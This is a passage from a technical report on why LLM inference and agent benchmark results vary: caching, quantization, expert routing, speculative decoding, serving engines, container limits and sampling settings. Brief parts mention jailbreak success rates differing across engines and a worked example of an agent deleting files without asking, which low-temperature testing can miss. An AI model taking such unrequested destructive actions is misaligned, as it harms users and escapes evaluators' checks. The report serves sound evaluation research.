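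Earlier results conflict on whether caching affects accuracy. Patodiya writes that Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) reported a systematic accuracy difference between cached and recomputed decoding, while Lorup (2026) found changes in both directions and no detectable net effect. Chodavarapu and Xu used other models and problems and did not check that each decoding path gave the same output when rerun. Patodiya's original scoring program marked 13 to 37 percent of the uncached answers wrong only because of their format, which made the cache appear to flip about four times as many answers as it did.

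### Quantization changes the function

Quantization stores weights in fewer bits, usually by dividing them into small groups and rounding each weight to a multiple of its group's scale *s*:

$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(w/s)$$

Suppose a 4-bit format has whole-number levels from −7 to 7, and the largest weight in a group is 0.70. The levels are then 0.10 apart, and a weight of 0.34 is rounded to 0.30. The quantized model uses 0.30 in every calculation, whatever the batch size or the order of addition. Even with exact arithmetic, its logits would differ from the original model's, because it is a different function that approximates the original. Low-precision kernels may add further rounding differences, as they did in llama.cpp.

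Khan and Kumar R compared the two kinds of change on Qwen3-0.6B by recording the top token at 12,407 positions in the original model's text. Changing only the shape of the pass left 99.1 percent of the choices the same. Rounding the weights left 98.4 percent the same at 8 bits, 95.0 percent at 6 bits, 80.9 percent at 4 bits and 21.6 percent at 3 bits. At positions where the altered computation put its top token at least two logits ahead, changing the shape of the pass had almost no effect, but the 4-bit model still chose a different token 4.3 percent of the time. Changing the shape of the pass mostly affects near ties, whereas quantization can also reverse choices that were not close. Khan and Kumar R used a very small model and the simplest form of rounding, so a large model with a carefully prepared 4-bit version would probably keep more of its original choices.

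Patodiya's expanded 4-bit weights show the same thing in an agent. They ran on the same 16-bit kernels as the original model, without the cache, so only the weight values differed. The agent's trajectory changed in 77 of 80 episodes.

Average accuracy can hide this, as it can with a change of number format, because answers gained and lost cancel out. Patodiya cites Dutta and colleagues (2024) as evidence that compressed models can match the original's average while disagreeing with it on a substantial share of individual items. In Patodiya's own test on 200 arithmetic problems without the cache, Qwen2.5-7B solved 183 at 16 bits, 184 at 8 bits, 180 at 4 bits and 178 at 3 bits. From those totals alone, a tester would have little reason to suspect that an agent built on the 4-bit version takes a different course in nearly every episode.

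### Expert routing

Many large models are mixtures of experts. In some of their layers, a router scores a set of sub-networks (the experts) for each token, keeps the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs. This saves computation because each token passes through only part of the model. But if the last expert kept and the first one dropped have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can swap them, and the token then passes through different weights. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for training such models, points out that this can happen independently at every layer and for every token.

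Reinforcement learning commonly uses one engine to generate text and another to update the model. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two such engines on a model with 24 expert layers. The engines chose different sets of experts in an average of 3.69 layers per position, and they agreed in all 24 at only 8 percent of positions. The differences between their logits had a spread of 0.457 at positions where at least seven layers disagreed, compared with 0.240 where every layer agreed. Swapped experts may have caused the larger differences, but larger numerical errors also make swaps more likely, so the influence could run the other way.

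Expert choices differ less often when the software stays the same. *Prefetch-Steered Routing* (2026) counted each token in each layer separately and found that batched and single-request passes chose identical experts in 94 percent of cases. Even without batching, the choices matched in only 94.9 percent of cases between computing text incrementally and computing it in one pass.

It is less clear whether these swaps make the final text less repeatable. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) trained small models with the same total size but different numbers of experts. Near ties made up 2.7 percent of routing decisions with 8 experts and 23.3 percent with 64, yet the outputs of the models with more experts were no less stable. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) varied the batch around a prompt and found that the mixture-of-experts models produced at least as many distinct completions as the dense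 models, which use all their weights for every token. The models also differed in size and serving code, so the comparison doesn't show that routing caused the result.

Some routing schemes depend on other requests by design. A server may limit how many tokens each expert accepts from a batch, so that one popular expert doesn't hold up the rest. Once an expert is full, the remaining tokens must either skip it or go to other experts, and *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes using other experts on the same GPU. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) examines how such limits can let one user's requests change the output for another, and notes that removing the limit prevents this.

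Other schemes save time by reducing the number of experts that a batch uses. In *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025), each token gets a few of its own top-ranked experts and may also use experts that other tokens in the batch have activated. This can greatly reduce accuracy. *BASE* (2026) compared its own method with a restricted version of this one, in which each token is guaranteed only one expert. With batches of eight on Qwen3-30B-A3B, *BASE* scored 53.3 points higher at almost the same speed. A difference that large is a distribution shift that more precise arithmetic would not remove.

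### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a fast drafter proposes several tokens and the full model checks them all in one pass. With greedy decoding, the server accepts the drafted tokens before the first one that differs from the full model's top choice, then adds that choice. In exact arithmetic, the text is the same as without the drafter.

Sampling needs a more careful rule. Let *q*(*x*) be the drafter's probability for token *x* and *p*(*x*) the full model's. The server accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, *p*/*q*). If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, *p* − *q*). The total probability of producing *x* is then

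$$q(x)\min\left(1,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)+\max\bigl(0,\;p(x)-q(x)\bigr)=p(x)$$

For example, suppose the drafter gives tokens A and B probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, while the full model gives each 50 percent. The server accepts A five times out of seven when the drafter proposes it, so A appears 50 percent of the time. The server replaces each rejected A with B, so B also appears 50 percent of the time, exactly as in the full model. The same seed may still give different text with and without the drafter, because the server uses the random draws differently in the two cases.

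*Lossless but Not Free* (2026) tested this guarantee on real models by comparing about 9,200 tokens generated with speculative decoding to as many generated without it. It detected no difference in how often each token appeared. The test could miss differences that depend on context and cancel out overall, but it would catch a badly wrong acceptance rule.

The guarantee assumes that checking several tokens at once gives the same logits as generating them one at a time, and rounding breaks that assumption. *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference* (Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets, 2026) tested Orthrus, a system whose developers describe it as strictly lossless, using greedy decoding on 1,190 prompts with outputs of up to 128 tokens. The released version of Orthrus matched ordinary decoding exactly on 45 percent of prompts in BF16, 87 percent in FP16 and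 all of them in FP32. The match rate in BF16 also varied widely by task. It was 88 percent for English grammar correction, 52 percent for Russian grammar correction and 12 percent for English stories. Divergence was more common where the model's predictions were less certain.

Khan and Kumar R confirmed that the width of the pass caused the outputs to differ. When they padded every pass to five tokens with dummy tokens, the outputs with and without drafting were identical on all 100 prompts.

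Most of these changes seem to affect wording. In one of Koziev and colleagues' examples, fluoride "may create damage" in ordinary decoding and "may cause damage" in the speculative version. Scores on arithmetic, programming and instruction-following tests rose in some cases and fell in others, with no systematic loss. Khan and Kumar R examined 52 multiple-choice answers in which speculative decoding had changed the text and both versions named an option. The option was the same every time. Neither study tested tool calls, where changing one word in an argument could matter more.

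*SpecPilot* (2026) notes that when a server checks drafts with a low-precision copy of the model, the check can change tokens even where the top candidates were not close in probability. Such faults are hard to detect because a test that requires identical text would reject sound systems, and a test of average accuracy can pass faulty ones.

### The same weights on different engines

Programs that serve the same weights make many of these choices differently. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five models on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, and on Hugging Face's transformers library as a reference. They used the same GPU type, 16-bit weights, greedy decoding and one request at a time. The largest gap was on GSM8K, where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 78.5 percent of problems on transformers and 61.9 percent on Ollama.

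The main causes were an extra token and a repetition penalty, rather than rounding. Ollama was adding the token to the start of the prompt, even though the testers had set it to pass the prompt through unchanged. The penalty, which Ollama applied by default, lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared and so interferes with step-by-step working. Removing the extra token raised the model's score by 7.4 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.7. LMDeploy, which scored 73.5 percent, was adding the same kind of token. The other three engines all scored within a quarter of a point of the reference.

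Pape and colleagues repeated every configuration with 12 seeds, and this model's GSM8K score on Ollama was the same each time, so rerunning the test there would not have exposed the problem.

The remaining numerical differences did not consistently raise or lower scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, switching off prefix caching raised the same model's score by 3.5 points on Ollama and lowered it by 0.5 on llama.cpp. LMDeploy picks arbitrarily between tokens with exactly equal scores, and making it always pick the one with the lower token ID reduced the GPQA score by 3.5 points. A 3.5-point change is only seven questions, which could easily be chance on a test this short.

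Another comparison, *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (2026), tested five frameworks with three models on six benchmarks. It attributes roughly 39 percent of the variability that users see with default settings to the choice of framework, and the rest to random sampling and differences in the frameworks' defaults.

Safety results can also shift. Pape and colleagues found that the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, varied by 8.9 points between engines for the DeepSeek model. Readers often can't check which engine a paper used. Of 2,257 conference papers that ran models locally and released no code, only 36 percent named the engine.

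## How a one-token difference becomes a different agent run

A small numerical difference usually changes a few words in a single answer without changing its meaning. In an agent run, a changed word may alter a tool call and therefore what the agent sees next, so of two runs that began identically, one can pass and the other fail.

### From a changed phrase to a failed patch

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* traces one such case. In a task from SWE-bench Verified, the agent had to change the Paginator class in the web framework Django so that programs could loop over its pages directly. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, while the model was still reasoning before its first tool call, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

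The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, but different tool calls followed. In the first run, the agent guessed the right file and searched only inside it, but it failed because it inserted the new method in a place that broke the program's syntax. In the second, it searched the whole directory, explored more of the code, found the correct place for the method, and passed.

Two runs aren't enough to show that the change of phrase caused the opposite outcomes, though the study presents it as the cause. The agent made many more choices after the runs diverged, and it might well pass on another attempt that began with the narrow search. To measure the effect of the phrase, a tester would have to restart the agent many times from each version and compare the success rates.

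Early differences in wording often become early differences in action. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) repeated runs of agents that place medical orders and compared their actions instead of their tokens. For three of the four combinations of two small models and two temperatures, the median position of the first difference was the first action. Different actions often led to the same result, and in all but one of the combinations the clinical content of the orders never differed. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B with sampling, where repeated runs entered different values on 28 of the 43 tasks that involved orders. Most of these values were codes or recorded measurements, but the medication differed on five tasks and the dose on three.

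### How long two runs stay identical

In a simple model, two runs that have agreed so far pick different tokens at the next step with probability *q*. The probability that they still agree after *n* tokens is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If *q* is 0.0001, or one token in 10,000, two 500-token answers would match 95 percent of the time. Two agent runs of 20,000 tokens would match only about 14 percent of the time, and half of all pairs would have diverged by about token 6,900.

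Real flips are concentrated at near ties, as *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, also notes. This concentration within a run has little effect on the chance that two runs match, which depends almost entirely on the sum of the flip probabilities. If a run had 40 near ties, each with a 5 percent chance of flipping, and no chance of a flip elsewhere, two runs would match 13 percent of the time. Differences in *q* between tasks matter more. If half of the tasks never diverged and the other half had a *q* of 0.0002, the average would still be 0.0001, but 51 percent of pairs would match after 20,000 tokens.

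In practice, agents diverge much sooner than a *q* of 0.0001 would suggest. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* recorded the first token at which pairs of runs differed, using a minimal agent program called nano-agent. For DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding, the median was token 5 at a temperature of 1.0 and token 56 at zero. For Qwen3-32B itself, it was token 9 at a temperature of 0.6 and token 32 at zero. Greedy decoding delayed the first difference by a few dozen tokens. The first difference typically came within the first 1 percent of the trajectory.

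In the simple model, a median of 56 tokens corresponds to a *q* of about 1.2 percent, more than a hundred times the value assumed above. That is probably too high as an average over a whole run, because the medians leave out any pairs that never diverged and the opening words of a reply may contain more near ties than the rest. But if *q* were 1 percent throughout, fewer than one pair in 10,000 would still match after 1,000 tokens.

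The positions also give some evidence about the cause. The Django runs split before any tool had returned a result, and medians of 32 and 56 tokens suggest that many other pairs did too. Because the prompt was the same and there was no random draw, the first difference in such a pair must come from the numerical computation. Timing or tool behaviour in the environment may still have added differences later in the run, and the study did not separate these from the numerical effects. Patodiya's episodes, where the testers changed only the cache, are better evidence of the effect the inference stack can have by itself.

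### Ten runs of the same agent

The main purpose of *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* was to measure how much the score varies. The researchers tested Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2, a larger coding model that they accessed through its developer's service. They ran each model in two scaffolds, nano-agent and R2E-Gym. A scaffold, also called a harness, is the agent software that surrounds a model. R2E-Gym is the fuller of the two programs, and DeepSWE-preview's developers had used it to train that model. The researchers ran each pairing at temperature zero and at the model developer's recommended temperature, and attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks ten times in each of the 12 resulting configurations. The 60,000 trajectories averaged about 31 tool calls each.

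The study's spread of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points is the gap between the best and worst of the ten runs in each configuration. This gap tends to grow with more runs, so the standard deviation better measures how far a single run is likely to be from the average. The table gives the standard deviation for both temperatures. The last column is the largest standard deviation that independent draws would produce at the success rate shown.

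| Model | Scaffold | Tasks solved at temperature zero | Standard deviation, temperature zero | Standard deviation, recommended temperature | Limit for independent draws, temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 22.3% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 20.4% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 19.2% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
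| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.8% | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 35.4% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

Setting the temperature to zero, which switches off the random draw, did not make any of these scores more stable. The standard deviation was the same in two of the six pairings and higher in the other four. Ten runs determine a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value, so the increases may be due to chance.

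### The limit set by independent draws

The last column uses the same formula as the coin-toss comparison for AIME. With 500 tasks and a success rate of 22 percent, independent draws have a standard deviation of at most 1.85 points. The greedy score of Qwen3-32B on R2E-Gym had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, about the same as tossing a weighted coin for every task. With only ten runs, though, the true figure could easily be nearer 1.4.

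All 12 configurations were below their limits, as expected if tasks differ in difficulty. Repeated attempts confirm that the tasks do differ. Devstral-2 on R2E-Gym at temperature zero solved 35.4 percent of tasks in an average run and about 60 percent at least once in five attempts. If every task had had the same 35.4 percent chance of being solved, five attempts would have solved 89 percent of them at least once.

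The limit also applies to how much an agent loop can enlarge small differences. According to the study, longer tasks should have more variable results because an early difference can compound over more steps, but the study did not compare tasks of different lengths. Each task ends in a pass or a fail, so once two runs have diverged enough that their outcomes are effectively independent draws, further divergence can't make the total vary more. Greater length could still increase the variation by making outcomes uncertain on tasks that an agent would otherwise always pass or always fail.

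All of this assumes that task outcomes are independent of one another, which isn't true of every benchmark. *WatchPoint* (2026) tests web-development agents on projects with about 20 tasks each. It compares agents that work alone with agents that get feedback from a simulated user after a failed first attempt. The simulated user doesn't affect first attempts, so the two sets of first attempts amount to the same test run twice. At temperature zero, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5 percent) changed between pass and fail with one model, and 104 of 820 (12.7 percent) with another. With the first model, 23 of the 50 projects had the same score both times, while in several others five to seven tasks flipped. With the second, one project's score dropped from 60 percent to 25 percent. Tasks within a project therefore seem to pass or fail together, which can make a score vary more than the formula for independent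 draws predicts.

### Stable totals, unstable tasks

Gains and losses on individual tasks largely cancel in an agent's total, as they do when the number format changes. If *k* tasks change outcome, each equally likely to change in either direction, the total typically moves by only about √*k* tasks, so sixteen changes would move it by about four.

*ReFold* (2026), a paper on shortening the transcripts of long agent runs, ran seven configurations twice on the same 50 tasks at temperature zero. In six of the seven pairs, the number of tasks solved changed by one to three, while two to seven tasks went from solved to unsolved and two to seven went the other way. For example, the agent with the longest context and no shortening solved 37 tasks in the first run and 39 in the second, losing three and gaining five.

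The seventh configuration, which ran closest to the limit on how much text the model could read, went from 17 tasks to 25. Working near that limit might make an agent less stable, since a slightly longer tool result can push other material out. But if each of the 18 flips in this pair had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as this one, 13 to 5, would occur about one time in ten. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* can't show whether losing material makes runs less stable, because both of its scaffolds kept the full transcript.

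These flips complicate comparisons between agents. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, reports on a Shandong University study that ran five models in three harnesses on nearly 500 software tasks. Changing the harness altered the outcome on a median of 13 percent of the 45 hardest tasks, but rerunning an unchanged setup also altered 13 percent. Someone who saw only one run of each harness might have concluded that the harnesses were good at different problems.

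The most capable current models also give inconsistent results on repeated attempts. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday assistant tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Each model was run three times per task in up to five harnesses and at three levels of reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest average score, passed 62.5 percent of single attempts. It passed at least one of three attempts in 75.1 percent of cases and all three in 48.8 percent. So in about 26 percent of cases, three attempts with the same settings included both a pass and a failure. Across all models and harnesses, the figure was 33 percent.

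Some of that inconsistency comes from the grading. In *ShellBench* a language model judges 90 of the 100 tasks, and a submission fails if it misses a single criterion. When Koc and colleagues had the judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. To measure how consistent the agent is, a tester would have to repeat the grading of the same submission as well as the agent's runs. SWE-bench Verified avoids this problem by using automated tests of the code, although such tests can be flaky too.

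### How many runs a comparison needs

The caution about single AIME scores applies to agents too. The median standard deviation across the 12 configurations in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* was 1.5 points. With that much variation, two single runs of the same agent would differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time and at least 3 points about a sixth of the time. Developers often report improvements of this size from single runs.

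The study derives the number of runs that a comparison needs. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single run's score and Δ the true difference between two agents. Each agent then needs

$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of the whole benchmark. The two *z* values depend on how often the tester is willing to be wrong. They are 1.96 and 0.84 for the usual standard, a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and an 80 percent chance of detecting one that does.

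| True difference | σ = 0.7 (lowest observed) | σ = 1.5 (median) | σ = 1.8 (highest observed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. Detecting a one-point gain at the median σ would take 36,000 attempts across the two agents, which few academic groups can afford. Lowering the chance of a false alarm to 1 percent also raises the number of runs needed to detect a two-point gain, from nine per agent to 14.

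The formula assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. The researchers tested this, and 11 of the 12 configurations were consistent with it, although ten runs would reveal only large departures. The formula also treats the 500 tasks as fixed. Extra runs give a more precise score on those tasks but don't reduce the uncertainty about how the agent would perform on others.

### Memory limits and the environment's share

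Repeated runs average out variation only if it differs from run to run. An environment can also shift every run in the same direction. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured one such effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents.

In this test the agent works inside a container, an isolated environment with its own memory and processor time. The software that runs containers has one setting for the resources it reserves for a container and another for the limit at which it shuts the container down. Anthropic originally set both to the amounts the benchmark recommends for each task, so a momentary rise in memory use could end a run. As many as 6 percent of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, and the scores did not match those on the public leaderboard, whose provider let containers temporarily exceed their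 allocation.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 percent of tasks to 0.5 percent. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points, more than chance would plausibly explain (p < 0.01).

Agents' higher success rate was not mainly due to fewer container crashes, since the two changes happened at different resource levels. Between strict enforcement and three times the recommended resources, errors fell by 3.7 points, but any gain in success was within the range of chance because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Between three times the recommended resources and no limit, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4 because the extra resources let agents use methods that had previously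 been impossible.

In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some language models start by installing the standard Python data-science packages. This works when the container has plenty of memory, but under a tight limit it runs out during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics using only Python's built-in tools, which needs much less memory. Anthropic describes this as a difference between models, but two runs of one model could in principle split the same way at a near tie between tokens early in the reasoning. Both runs could reach a solution in a large container, but the run that installs the packages would crash in a small one, so the memory limit would determine whether the one-token difference affected the score.

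A fixed memory limit shifts the distribution of outcomes, although Anthropic calls these effects noise. Repeating the test under a tight limit only gives a more exact estimate of the lower score. Two teams could each run an agent 36 times and confidently report scores several points apart because one gave its containers more memory. Other conditions vary between runs. Anthropic noticed that pass rates seemed to change with the time of day, probably because the model service responds more slowly when busy, but did not measure this. It recommends running tests at several times and on several days to average out such effects.

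The size of the effect depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, raising the available memory to five times the baseline increased the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic gives no significance test for that increase, and with this number of attempts some of it could be chance. SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources, so memory limits probably account for little of the run-to-run variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. The Terminal-Bench result was in the same direction for other Anthropic models, but the company had not rigorously tested models from other developers. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups.

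### How Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its limits

Anthropic recommends that developers of public benchmarks specify both the reserved resources and the shutdown limit for each task, and set them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a shutdown limit of three times the recommended resources met this condition and cut infrastructure errors by about two-thirds.

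Version 2.1 of the benchmark, released in May 2026, corrected 28 of the 89 tasks. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, some of those had resource budgets too tight for valid solutions to finish, and others had broken because outside software later changed. Version 3.0 introduced a new set of tasks but had a similar problem. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), by one of the benchmark's reviewers, reports that agents were failing some tasks because their resource budgets were too small. A single failed run can't show whether a task is impossible within its limits or too hard for the agent. The reviewers found the pattern by examining agents' behavior across the whole set.

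Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench followed in August 2026, with 66 tasks. The maintainers calibrated it using Anthropic's method, which is to run the tasks with far more resources than they should need, then choose a reasonable setting that leaves the scores unchanged. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study, ran the calibration experiments. The maintainers also gave every task the same eight-hour time limit, which frontier models now rarely or never reach. The benchmark therefore tests what agents can do with ample resources, and an agent that scores well on it could still fail often in a small container with a short deadline.

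The maintainers treat a change of resources as a change to the test itself. Under their new version numbering, a change in the first number means that earlier results are no longer comparable and testers must rerun their agents. If only the second number changes, testers can regrade their existing runs. If only the third changes, existing scores remain valid.

Calibration removed most of the timeouts, but the setup still had some effect. According to Terminal-Bench, the remaining errors are mostly model refusals and outputs that exceed the maximum length. Claude Sonnet 5, which had particular trouble with length, used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes hit the output cap or the time limit. The maintainers had not enabled a setting that raises the cap to 128,000 tokens, and they acknowledge that enabling it might have helped.

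## What temperature and other decoding settings change

An agent's decoding settings control how the software picks tokens and how many the model may produce. They include temperature, top-p, top-k, reasoning effort and the output cap. Testers often lower the temperature to make results steadier, but this also changes how often the agent takes each possible action, so the same weights can behave like different agents at two temperatures.

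### A rare action over a hundred decisions

Suppose an agent makes 100 independent decisions in each run. Each time, it chooses between a normal action and an unwanted one, such as deleting a file without asking. At temperature 1 the unwanted action has a 2 percent chance. The share of runs in which it happens at least once is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{100}\approx 0.87$$

Temperature divides the logits, so the odds between two options at temperature *T* are their odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/*T*. If the odds against an unwanted action are 49 to 1 at temperature 1, they are 49 squared, or 2,401 to 1, at temperature 0.5.

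| Temperature | Chance per decision | Runs with at least one unwanted action |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2% | 87% |
| 0.7 | 0.38% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 4% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A test at temperature zero would never show a behaviour that occurs in most runs of the same agent at temperature 1.

Greedy decoding always picks the more likely option, which may be the unwanted one. Suppose a run contains a single important decision between two actions, and the unwanted action has a 51 percent chance at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 it has a 52 percent chance, and at zero the agent takes it every time. Because the two actions are almost equally likely, a rounding difference could also change the rate of the unwanted action from 100 percent to zero under greedy decoding, while barely changing it under sampling.

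Temperature changes the probabilities of individual tokens, and several tokens may lead to the same action. Suppose that at temperature 1, one opening token has a 40 percent chance and leads to the normal action, while three others have a 20 percent chance each and all lead to the unwanted one. The agent then takes the unwanted action 60 percent of the time at temperature 1, 43 percent at 0.5 and never at zero, so an evaluation that uses greedy decoding would miss the action the agent takes most often at temperature 1.

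In real runs, the decisions depend on one another and each action takes many tokens, so testers can rarely calculate the rate at one temperature from the rate at another. They have to measure it at the temperature they care about.

### Success rates at different temperatures

Ordinary task success can shift just as much. The table compares the SWE-bench Verified averages that *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found at temperature zero with those it found at each developer's recommended temperature.

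| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Success at recommended temperature | Success at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 20.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 22.3% |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 63.8% |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% | 35.4% |

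DeepSWE-preview's losses of 11 and 15 points are far too large to be due to chance. Devstral-2 shows no significant difference, but its temperature of 0.2 is already close to greedy decoding. If the less likely of two options has a 40 percent probability at temperature 1, it has only a 12 percent probability at 0.2. The result is therefore weak evidence of how Devstral-2 would perform at 1.0.

The choice of temperature can reverse a ranking. In the R2E-Gym scaffold, DeepSWE-preview beats Qwen3-32B, the model its developers started from, by 10.5 points at the recommended temperatures but trails it by 3.1 points at temperature zero. A tester who saw only the temperature-zero results would conclude that the extra training had made the model worse.

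A likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains such models on many sampled attempts at each task, raising the probability of the tokens in the successful ones. This improves the paths that sampling tends to reach, but always taking the top token gives one particular path, which may never have come up in training. The model may also have come to rely on randomness. If a command fails and the model still ranks the same command highest, a greedy agent is likely to repeat it, while a sampling agent will eventually try something else. A model trained at a low temperature could likewise do worse at a higher one, because it had little practice recovering from the odd tokens that a higher temperature produces.

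The scores are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. Qwen3-32B, which lacks the extra training, does not score lower on nano-agent at temperature 0. But the comparison was with 0.6, not 1.0, and the study doesn't report the temperature at which DeepSWE-preview's developers trained it. Running both models at both 0.6 and 1.0 would help separate the effect of training from that of temperature.

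Temperature has little effect on some agents. *Devstral* (Mistral AI and All Hands AI, 2025) reports that Devstral-Small, a coding model with 24 billion parameters, scored between 42.4 and 43.6 percent pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified at temperatures of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. Chance alone can shift the score of a single 500-task run by more than this 1.2-point range.

Temperature can affect models in opposite directions in the same environment. *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?* (2026) ran agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, at temperatures of 0 and 0.3. With one set of written advice in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B ran to 50 steps in 58 percent of episodes at 0 and 80 percent at 0.3, while Qwen2.5-32B did so in about 22 percent at both temperatures. Two other models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, finished in fewer steps at 0.3 than at 0.

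The best temperature also depends on what the agent software does with the output. *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026) tested a planner for physical tasks that generates several candidate actions and picks one. The planner succeeded 52.6 percent of the time at temperature zero, where the candidates barely differ. Its success rate peaked at 60.0 percent at a temperature of 1.25 and dropped sharply at 1.75 and above, where too many candidates were incoherent or physically impossible.

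### One attempt or many

Testing whether an agent can ever do something may require a different temperature from measuring how it usually performs. Suppose an agent solves an easy task 90 percent of the time at a low temperature and 70 percent at a high one, and a hard task 2 percent of the time at the low temperature and 10 percent at the high one. With one attempt per task, the low temperature gives the better average, 46 percent against 40. With ten attempts, the agent almost always solves the easy task at least once at either temperature, so nearly all the difference comes from the hard task. The average chance of solving a task at least once is then 59 percent at the low temperature and 83 percent at the high one.

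For any single task, the best temperature doesn't depend on the number of attempts, because whatever raises the chance of success in one attempt also raises the chance of at least one success in ten. It can depend on the number of attempts when success is averaged over tasks. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026) proves that the best temperature never falls as the number of attempts grows if average success has a single peak as temperature varies and a rise in temperature favours, in proportion, the tasks with lower success rates. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) adds that the choice of temperature matters most for tasks that need roughly as many attempts as the tester allows. One well-tuned temperature is therefore often enough.

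Devstral-Small was an exception to the usual pattern. Given four attempts per task, it solved 62.0 percent of tasks at a temperature of 0.1 and 60.4 percent at 1.0. *Devstral* calls this counter-intuitive, though the 1.6-point gap could be due to chance.

### How truncation removes rare tokens

Top-p and top-k give the tokens they exclude a probability of exactly zero. In the 100-decision example, suppose a single token determines each decision. The normal action has a 98 percent chance at temperature 1, so with top-p at 0.95 its token alone exceeds the threshold, and the unwanted action never occurs. With top-p at 0.99, both actions remain possible, and 87 percent of runs contain the unwanted one.

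Truncation can also turn a gradual effect of temperature into a sudden one. If the decoder applies temperature first and top-p is 0.95, the normal action still has a probability of just over 95 percent at a temperature of 1.3, so the unwanted action stays excluded. At 1.4, the normal action's probability falls to 94.2 percent, and the unwanted action can be sampled again, with a 5.8 percent chance per decision. The share of affected runs jumps from zero to 99.8 percent.

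Top-k works differently because it ignores how large the probabilities are. With *k* at 20, an unwanted action ranked second remains available however unlikely it is. Top-k does remove the long tail of the vocabulary. If all the tokens below the top 20 had a combined chance of 0.1 percent at each step, an agent without truncation would still pick about 20 of them in a run of 20,000 tokens.

Raising the temperature makes these tail tokens more common, which may explain a result from a joint exercise by government AI institutes. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two unnamed models on cybersecurity puzzles, with ten attempts per puzzle at temperatures from 0.55 to 1.15. Model E was sampled without truncation. On Intercode CTF, a set of 79 puzzles, its average score fell by 39 percent between the lowest and highest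 temperatures, while its number of distinct tool calls rose by 142 percent. Model F, with top-p at 0.95 and top-k at 64, was largely unaffected.

Seah and colleagues suggest that truncation protected Model F. The two models differ in other ways too, and the exercise did not include a run of Model E with Model F's limits, which would have tested the idea directly. Model E was the one that declined, according to both the detailed results and the statistical analysis, but the report's list of key findings swaps the two models.

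Truncation does not reliably prevent rare actions, because it works one token at a time and a harmful command may begin with the same common tokens as a harmless one.

### Output limits and reasoning effort

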